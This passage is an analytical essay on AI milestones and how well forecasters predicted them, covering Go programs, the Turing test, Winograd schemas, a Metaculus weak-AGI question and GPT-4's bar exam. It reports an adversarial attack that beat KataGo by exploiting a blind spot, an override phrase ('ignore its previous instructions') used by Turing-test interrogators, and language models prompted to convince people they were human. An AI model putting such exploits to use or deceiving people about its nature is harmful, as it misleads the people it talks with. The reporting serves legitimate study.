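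Go programs improved fairly steadily. Grace's 2013 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs gained a little under one stone a year in challenge matches during the 1990s, and that the program Zen gained close to one dan a year on a Go server from 2009. Stones are a measure of handicap because the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, each of which makes up for roughly one amateur grade.

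Professional grades are much closer together than amateur grades. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional grade as a third of a stone, which puts a 9-dan professional at about amateur 9 dan. Bostrom described Zen as 6 dan in 2012. On this scale, a program starting at that level and gaining a dan a year would catch a 9-dan professional in three years. It would need a decade only if each professional grade also took a year.

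Handicap games give a similar starting point. According to Wikipedia, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya in 2012 with a four-stone handicap, which corresponds to about 5.5 dan. Two years later a four-stone win was still the best result Schaeffer and his colleagues could cite, so progress may have been slowing. Lee may also have been a stone or two stronger than the veterans who gave these handicaps. The table starts from mid-2014 and shows when programs would have caught the top player under different assumptions.

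| Gap in 2014 | At one stone a year | At half a stone a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 stones | late 2017 | 2021 |
| 5.5 stones | late 2019 | 2025 |

Only the date in the last cell is close to a decade after AlphaGo's win. At the old rate of progress, the win would have come about two to four years later.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump more directly, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would match it, and reports that jumps of more than ten years are rare. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77% of the games, which put it more than four years ahead of its rivals at the old rate. By May 2017 DeepMind rated a newer version three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee, so the AlphaGo series gained at least seven years of progress in about two.

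Spending on hardware explains some of the milestone's early arrival. AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, while the programs at one event in late 2014 ran on two-core laptops. But hardware can't explain most of it, because Grace found that each doubling of computing power added less strength than the one before, and AlphaGo beat nearly every rival program even when running on a single machine.

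The jump was real, but "a decade" describes people's surprise better than it describes the trend. Some of the surprise came from outdated information. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a programmer's blog post, describes how it had become folk knowledge among programmers that computers were terrible at the game, and how programmers enjoyed being good at something computers were bad at.

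### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so a sceptic could still argue that its understanding came from human players. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random play. A single network replaced AlphaGo's two, producing both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and the program no longer used fast playouts.

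AlphaGo Zero's network guided a tree search, which usually found better moves than the network's first guesses. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won the game, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten other top professionals online. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as a reasonable date for superhuman play, at least thirty years after programs passed human beginners.

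AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. A 2016 survey of AI researchers included a harder milestone, beating the best players after training on only as many games as they have played, and AlphaGo Zero was far from meeting it.

Yet the result did refute the idea behind Levy's forecast, that the great obstacle was getting experts' knowledge into the machine. The machine turned out not to need it. DeepMind then applied nearly the same program to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and it beat the strongest existing program in each. Nobody could have done that with Deep Blue, so AlphaGo's success is better evidence of general progress than the chess match was.

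### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Marcus

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this could happen. Hanson expected broad ability to require many parts and much accumulated knowledge, which many organisations would develop and trade.

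In January 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that time was short, though Deep Blue had not been. He said he had earlier told people privately that a jump of this kind would be a warning sign. A private commitment made in advance is better than none, but outsiders can't check what he committed to, or what he would have concluded if Go programs had stayed on trend.

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero had improved by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of knowledge that, on Hanson's view, was supposed to prevent rapid gains. He added that one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design. He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

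Someone who bet against an event can still reasonably claim it as support for their view if the event was even less likely on the rival view. If AlphaGo's success had a 10% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 2% chance on Hanson's, it favours Yudkowsky's view by a Bayes factor of 5.

Hanson denied that his view had made AlphaGo Zero's success any less likely. He replied that computer science had always produced simple general tools with superhuman results on particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed only that simple tools would not be enough for the whole range of work in an economy, not that there were none left to find, and he thought one capable program that used mainly one tool was hardly any evidence about that. His reply is consistent with what he had argued before, but it goes too far, because a program that does better after its designers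 remove the specialised parts should count at least a little against the view that specialised parts are what matters.

When a reader asked Hanson what would change his mind, another suggested a long run of AI systems that grew more capable without growing more complex. Hanson agreed that this kind of evidence would be most relevant. Language models have since provided much of it. One basic network design, made larger and trained on more data, learned to translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, also sides with Yudkowsky on his 2008 dismissal of Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand.

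His expectation about a lone laboratory has proved less accurate. In 2017 he wrote that nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind had special chips, special expertise or both. Gwern's *‘AlphaGo’ directory* lists two programs from 2019, Facebook's reimplementation ELF OpenGo and David Wu's more efficient KataGo. Several companies also built language models, and none got far ahead of the others.

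In 2016 Yudkowsky had said that a next sign would be a similar jump in machine programming, to things people had considered impossibly hard for AI. Five years later OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems, of which GPT-3 had solved none. That looks like the jump he described, although a smaller public model, GPT-J, had already solved 11.4%.

In a January 2016 essay on the Fan Hui match, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that it was still unclear whether the technique would work outside games, which have fixed rules and allow unlimited practice, and that AI was still far from mastering language and common sense. He also pointed out that AlphaGo combined neural networks with classical search, so its success could not be credited to neural networks alone. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, he noted that its designers had still built in the rules and the tree search.

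Marcus was right about AlphaGo, which could not read a sentence, and its hybrid design has lasted. DeepMind later modeled a system that searches for mathematical proofs on AlphaGo's successors. But the essay gave little indication of how soon programs would be able to use language. Within seven years, programs trained mainly to predict text were answering questions and holding conversations on almost any subject. They did this without AlphaGo's search, so AlphaGo's success and its limits were both weak evidence about whether such programs would arrive.

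### What the professionals changed their minds about

Go players argued more about creativity than about general intelligence. Commentators first suspected that AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee was a mistake. AlphaGo's policy network estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand, so imitation alone would hardly ever have produced the move. Its search, however, had found that the move led to good positions. Fan Hui, who was watching, called it beautiful and said it was not a human move.

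Lee says in the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* that he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move, and that the program was surely creative. He did not redefine creativity to exclude the machine. After an AlphaGo version won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, Ke Jie wrote that humans had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, only for computers to show that they were wrong.

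People learned from the machines' play, which suggests that the machines had found something new in the game. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes a marked improvement in professional play in the following years. He cites research by Shin, Kim and Kim, who attribute this to Leela Zero, a public program that let players see the reasoning behind a move as well as the move itself. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

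### Amateurs beat the superhuman programs

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was by then far stronger than any human. Their later attack won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program.

The trick was to let KataGo build a closed ring of stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo kept rating the group as safe until it was too late to save, though a competent human would see the danger many moves ahead. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had the same weakness. Nobody outside DeepMind could try the method on AlphaGo, which the company had retired.

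AlphaGo still met the milestone in the 1997 and 2014 forecasts by beating the best players in serious games under normal rules. Nobody has solved Go on the full board, which would mean proving what happens when both sides play perfectly. Schaeffer's group did that for checkers in 2007.

The natural inference from the victory, that a program able to beat champions must understand basics such as when a group of stones is alive, holds up less well. KataGo had learned something that matched this concept in almost every position that good players reach, but failed in positions they avoid. Russell, who had been careful in 2016, said after Pelrine's games that people had once again been too quick to credit machines with superhuman intelligence. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three fixes for the weakness, including training on the attacks themselves. Each worked against the old attacks,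 but newly trained attackers beat all three.

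## The Turing test and Winograd schemas: two tests of language understanding

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of conversation, which he called the imitation game. In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The conversation can turn to any subject, whereas chess and Go each test a single skill.

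Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

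That second forecast was only about how people would talk, since Turing considered whether machines think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he gave a reason to take success in the game seriously. Examiners use similar questioning in oral examinations to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine defending the choice of words in a sonnet it had written. The examiner suggests comparing someone to a winter's day, and the machine objects that nobody wants that. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

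Turing's forecast was about a much easier test than this. An average interrogator with five minutes may never ask a searching question. The 70% limit is also generous, because an interrogator guessing at random would still be right half the time. Turing was predicting how capable programs would be by 2000, and he did not say that a machine at that level would be thinking.

### Eugene Goostman

By 2000, ordinary desktop computers had far more storage than Turing's figure, but no program played the game that well. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a chatbot had passed the test for the first time. The chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

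At the Royal Society in London, thirty judges chatted with the program Eugene Goostman for five minutes each, and ten of them took it for a human. The organisers had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark, counting anything above 30% as a pass, so the program passed by one judge. Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, publicly disputed the result, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

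### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Ray Kurzweil, whose predicted date for chess had been only a year off, bet $20,000 against him, with the proceeds going to charity. It was the first bet administered by the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking.

Kurzweil (2002) published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*, and they are far stricter than Turing's five minutes of questioning. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of two of the three people.

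Kurzweil had an obvious interest in accepting Goostman, but he rejected it and posted a transcript to show why. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. His case is a good argument for agreeing on rules early, since he had done so twelve years before and could hardly have accepted Goostman without looking foolish.

The bet is still open. In 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the prediction platform Metaculus, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass this version of the test before 2030. Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. It pays out only when Long Now announces a winner, so part of the difference may come from doubt about whether anyone will organise the trials. Even if Kurzweil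 wins, he may have been wrong about how machines would get there. He expected scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain, but the language models that now come closest to passing draw little on such work.

### What happened in 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the three-party game with modern systems. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates, then repeated the experiment with 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

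Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that they included to check that interrogators could spot a weak program. Every language model received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with recent news and details of the study. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't claim to know much about the world. The researchers had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

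The table shows how often interrogators chose the program over the real person.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

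Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. Interrogators identified the human correctly in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona and 64% without it, both below his limit of 70%. His storage estimate was much further off. Llama's 405 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up about 6,500 times as many binary digits as he allowed.

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of Reading's pass mark among the online workers, which also shows how little Goostman's pass meant. Some of the interrogators who chose ELIZA as the human explained that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

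Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't reliably distinguish it from a person. GPT-4.5 did better than that. Interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time, while a perfect imitation of the other participants would have scored 50%. They must often have noticed a difference between the two witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion, because the persona matched their idea of how a person types better than the real people did.

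The conversations were mostly undemanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. The witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons they gave for a verdict. Turing had foreseen this, and wrote that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid giving itself away.

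Jones and Bergen give two replies to the objection that the persona, six years older than Goostman, repeats the same trick. The better one is that the persona was a page of instructions to a general system that could have followed different ones, whereas Goostman's developers had spent years building a single character. They also argue that superficial tricks can't explain success in a three-party game, because the program has to seem more human than an actual person each time. This is less convincing if the interrogators are themselves judging by superficial style. By 2025 such systems could easily have handled Turing's questions about the sonnet, but few interrogators asked such questions. Anyone who wanted evidence for Turing's inference would have learned more from using the models for an afternoon than from the win rates.

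*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) later reported a similar result from a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, and the model met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance. But with so few games, judges who could identify the human two times in three might still have produced this result by bad luck.

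### A quiet reception

Deni Ellis Béchard writes in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5's success "barely made the news", and attributes this to the AI effect. In early 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect general intelligence and proposed a "Turing-AGI Test".

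Some of this calm was justified. Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that people are poor judges of machines back to 1964, and the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaviour in conversation could not settle whether a machine is intelligent. Critics who repeated these arguments in 2025 were not inventing new objections in response to the result. The result was also not very surprising. In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, a question about a similar text-only test, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. For someone who had given this result the same chance, it could raise the probability of any broader hypothesis by a factor of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

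Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a system seems and only indirectly measures intelligence. Turing's second forecast has done worse than his first, because anyone who says that machines think can still expect to be contradicted.

### A test made of pronouns

Long before GPT-4.5, Goostman's victory had strengthened the case for a different kind of test. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed one, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010, partly because conversation is so hard to judge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. Two of the paper's co-authors, Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis (the reviewer of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*), helped Levesque design the challenge. Gary Marcus is another co-author.

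A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and the change reverses what a pronoun refers to. Levesque named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The best-known schema starts with this sentence:

> The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.

The question is what is too large, and the answer is the trophy. Changing the last word to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. Readers get this right without noticing that "it" is ambiguous, apparently because they know how objects and containers work.

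The program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as picking the nearest noun must be right for one version and wrong for the other, so it will score 50% on average. The only useful clue is the changed word, and Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern tried to stop programs from exploiting it through simple word associations. They ruled out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. They reasoned that a program without such shortcuts would need common sense. But they could exclude only the shortcuts they had thought of, and they checked which words often appear together by counting Google results.

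Good schemas proved hard to write. Davis produced about three an hour, and the standard collection never grew beyond 285 sentences. The only competition was held at a major AI conference in 2016. Its organisers started with sixty ambiguous pronouns of the kind found in children's books and other published writing, because these were easier to collect. Six programs entered, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge that their developers had entered by hand to solve the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

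### From guessing to 90%

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the full collection, 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences that most researchers used. By November a group led by Keisuke Sakaguchi had reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people.

Both groups used language models, which first learn to predict missing words in an enormous amount of text. Nobody gives them rules about trophies or pronouns. One way to apply a model to a schema is to replace the pronoun with each candidate noun and see which version the model assigns a higher probability. Developers can improve the score by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on similar problems. Sakaguchi's group fine-tuned Facebook's RoBERTa model on tens of thousands of such problems.

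Contamination was possible because Davis had put the original schemas on the web years earlier. But it can't easily explain a model's June 2019 score of 89.0% on a version of the challenge whose test sentences came from a previously unreleased collection.

### What the designers conceded

Kocijan and colleagues write that the Winograd Schema Challenge "has largely been overcome". By their account, its designers had expected that a program that solved it would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could act intelligently in the way Turing had described. Kocijan and colleagues say both inferences "turned out to be false" and call the defeat "sobering".

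In terms of the worked example at the start, the designers raised the probability that a machine without common sense would succeed, and they admitted that their earlier estimate had been wrong. They explained that they had assumed machines would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. Their sentences also covered only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing, for example, about what one person believes about another's beliefs. And they hadn't required a program to explain its answers, because they wanted a test that was easy to mark.

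Others had raised the main reservations years before the result. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. That April the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, which is roughly what Kocijan did. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing would convince them that a program was intelligent, and in 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring explanations. Dan Weld gave a similar warning at Beyond the Turing Test, a 2015 workshop that Marcus organised. The designers heard these reservations but continued to treat success as evidence of intelligence until programs succeeded.

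Kocijan and colleagues say these critics were all correct, which is too generous to Hofstadter. He expected engineers to invent tricks for a "very narrow type of linguistic disambiguation problem", but the decisive advance was a general method that needed only some fine-tuning for the challenge. Larger models of the same kind could soon do far more than resolve pronouns. The critics were right about what the 2019 program could do, but they gave little hint of what its method would lead to. Its high Winograd score was poor evidence that a machine had common sense. The score was better evidence that machines with a broad command of language were coming, and better evidence of that than Deep Blue's win had been.

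The paper is also less clear about the future than about the past. It suggests harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use language models for both every day, but the paper does not say what success at either would show. Earlier, it says that the abilities of systems like ChatGPT, even if consistent, would not prove that intelligent machines exist. The designers had reasonably learned to distrust their own tests, but they did not say what result would persuade them.

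### WinoGrande and the hunt for shortcuts

Researchers had begun looking for flaws in the schemas before the scores rose. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%, could be solved through ordinary word associations. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired or removed. "Repaired" suggests the roof, because people repair roofs far more often than trees.

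Even if a program got all 37 of those sentences right, it would need 88.6% on the other 236 to reach 90.1% overall, so obvious associations can explain very little of the result. Less obvious ones might explain more. To make a more meaningful test, Sakaguchi's group paid online workers to write roughly 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande. They gave each worker a random topic for variety and told them to avoid giveaway associations. The group then repeatedly trained simple classifiers on some of the problems, tested them on the rest, and discarded those the classifiers usually got right. A problem that such a crude program could solve probably contained a statistical cue to the answer.

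RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, against 94% for people. This suggested that its 90.1% on the original test overstated its ability, although the same paper had obtained that score by training RoBERTa on WinoGrande problems. Kocijan and colleagues judge that many of WinoGrande's problems don't come close to meeting Levesque's rules, and report that language models soon approached human scores on it as well.

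In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed much of the apparent progress to lenient scoring, cues left in the sentences, and knowledge that models had picked up from their vast training data. One remedy was to give credit only when a program solved both sentences of a pair, which cuts the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Performance dropped substantially under their stricter conditions. This is good evidence against a strong reading of the 2019 results, but Kocijan and colleagues note that Elazar's group studied models with special training for the task. The findings are therefore weak evidence about later models that solved schemas without such training. Knowledge from training data is also not necessarily a defect, because a model that learned from ordinary text how trophies fit into suitcases acquired some of the knowledge that the test was supposed to detect.

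### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

One response to the weakness of single tests is to demand several at once. A Metaculus question that opened in 2020 asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on WinoGrande or a comparable version of the Winograd challenge;
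- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so that nobody can meet the criteria by packaging four separate programs together. It should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress in the game.

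Each condition has caused problems. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Critics have pointed out that an interrogator could identify most public chatbots by asking for something their developers forbid. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is hard to check because companies rarely disclose that data. AI companies also have little commercial reason to train their best language models to play an old Atari game.

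A system that nobody would call general could also meet the criteria as worded. A developer could fine-tune one language model on all four tasks, and it might be no better at anything else. Some forecasters therefore insist that forecasts on the question cover only its stated criteria, whatever its title suggests.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four parts as met, all but the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. His count combines results from three different models, but the question requires a single model to pass every part. OpenAI also reported WinoGrande scores of only 77.7% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both below 90%. A newer model could probably pass the three parts together.

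The median forecast has moved in both directions. It was 18 October 2025 when someone opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, where one bettor bet on "no" because of the video game and the requirement for a unified system. Metaculus gave a median of 23 June 2028 in one 2026 listing and 3 September 2027 in a later one, from the middle of the year. The mid-2026 forecast also implied a 25% chance that a system would meet the criteria by 23 September 2026. The question remains open.

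Forecasters who expected success by October 2025 were wrong about the question as written, though they foresaw much of what language models could do by then. Sceptics would be unwise to take comfort from the miss while the clearest remaining obstacle is a video game that few developers are trying to beat.

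## The bar exam and university exams

An exam written for people seems a convenient milestone because examiners have already set the questions, the marking scheme and the pass mark. The American bar exam, which law graduates in most states must pass before they can practise, is demanding. Candidates typically have seven years of higher education and spend weeks or months preparing for the exam, but about one in five still fails at the first attempt.

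In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the legal technology researchers Bommarito and Katz gave the closely related model GPT-3.5 a practice version of the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that the model answered 50.3% of the questions correctly with the best prompt and settings the researchers found. Guessing would give 25%, the average candidate gets 68%, and about 60% is enough in many states if the rest of the exam goes well. After two decades of work on related tasks, they had not expected the model to do so well. They thought it "quite possible" that a model would pass the bar within "0-18 months".

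GPT-4 passed in March 2023, about ten weeks after the paper's date. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted that the low end of the range had proved accurate. The forecast was good but loose, since Bommarito and Katz gave no probability and their abstract predicted a pass only on the multiple-choice part. They also had a hint, because they based the 18-month window on "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and about another family of models. Their later paper on GPT-4, however, credits the forecast to the rate of improvement between earlier GPT models, which makes it look more like an extrapolation anyone could have made.

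### How GPT-4 passed

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam, a 12-hour exam that most states use.

| Part | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Six essays | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Two performance tests | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

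Pass marks range from 260 to 273, depending on the state. OpenAI reported the total as 298.

Software marked the multiple-choice answers. Two of the paper's four authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the written work by comparing it with good answers from real candidates. They gave GPT-4's essays an average of 4.2 out of 6, and most states treat 4 as a pass. They showed samples to colleagues, who rated the answers as highly or higher. Official graders, by contrast, follow a detailed guide, practise on a common set of essays and don't know whose work they are marking. Katz and colleagues also gave the model each part of a question separately, because it then wrote fuller answers. Two of the authors had published the forecast, so the test had no independent judge.

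These weaknesses don't change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. With 157 points from multiple choice, it needed 116 of the 200 written points to reach 273, the highest pass mark. By the researchers' conversion, that requires an average of about 3.5 out of 6 on the written answers, so GPT-4 would have passed even if they had graded it fairly generously. But if its writing had been as weak as ChatGPT's, it would have scored 254, which is a fail everywhere.

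The multiple-choice score has also held up. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran that part fifty times and got 75.6% right on average, against the original 75.7%. With a bare prompt the average fell to 70.9%, which would lower the exam score by about eight points but still pass comfortably.

### Where the "90th percentile" came from

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers made headlines. OpenAI gave no source for it, and the national examiners don't publish percentiles. A draft of the Katz paper mentioned a chart "generally available online". Martínez found that a chart from the February 2019 sitting in Illinois, which then used a similar exam, put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

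February candidates are the wrong group to compare GPT-4 with, because most of them failed the exam in July and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez compared GPT-4 with candidates from a July sitting in Illinois, then estimated its rank among first-time candidates and among those who passed.

| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
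| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 to 48 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. He estimated that the average first-time candidate scores 287.6, about ten points below GPT-4 and well above the usual pass mark of 270. Most first-time candidates pass, so a model can pass by more than 20 points and still rank near the middle of that group.

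The figures for the written work are the least reliable because the researchers marked it themselves. Martínez calculated that if official graders had given GPT-4 nine points fewer, its written work would have ranked below the 5th percentile of successful candidates. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected his conclusion about the ranking. Martínez did not dispute that GPT-4 had passed, and he considered its improvement impressive. His method puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so GPT-4 gained about 60 percentile points, compared with the 80 OpenAI had claimed.

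### What a pass shows about a model

Illinois Tech, Katz's university, drew a much larger inference in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), which presented the result as proof that a program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected within days, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suspected contamination in OpenAI's exam results generally, because GPT-4 could solve easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those they tried from after 12 September, around when its training data ended. They also thought OpenAI's check for copied questions was too crude, since it searched for exact strings of characters and would miss a question with the names changed. In a note, however, they acknowledged that the bar exam seemed to be an exception,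 because its essay questions came from July 2022, after GPT-4's main training data ended.

Their main objection is that the bar exam tests knowledge of legal rules more than the practical skills lawyers use at work. This would hold even if GPT-4 had never seen any of the questions. Examiners can accept this limitation for people, because someone who has learned the rules has usually picked up other abilities too, such as working through an unfamiliar problem. A model trained on an enormous amount of legal text may pass with much shallower reasoning.

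The objection is that a pass can be weaker evidence of a lawyer's skills in a model than in a person, which means it has a smaller Bayes factor. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of people with those skills pass, and 15% of people without them. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person has the skills by 6. If a model with the skills would also pass 90% of the time, but a model without them would pass 60% of the time because of what it has read, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

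Katz argued, in Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*, that the bar is an especially important test for AI because of the skills it demonstrates. His best evidence is the performance test, in which candidates get a case file and a small library of law from an imaginary state and must rely on nothing else. Knowing real law can even be a handicap. Katz and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to find this part harder than the essays, but they gave the model 4.2 out of 6 on both. This is a good answer to the charge that the model was only recalling rules, though it rests on two tasks that the researchers marked themselves. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a review of language models in legal practice, describes the drafting as impressive but treats one pass as weak evidence of how a model would handle real legal problems.

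### AI in legal work since 2023

Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might still invent sources and that people should check its work. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases around the world involving invented material, many of them brought by people without a lawyer. The count depends on how many people use these tools carelessly as well as how often the tools make mistakes.

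Bar examiners have little reason to test whether candidates make up precedents, because people rarely do it. The performance test also supplies all the necessary cases. GPT-4's pass therefore gave almost no information about whether it would invent precedents, the fault that has since caused lawyers the most public trouble. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more directly than any evidence they could cite in 2023.

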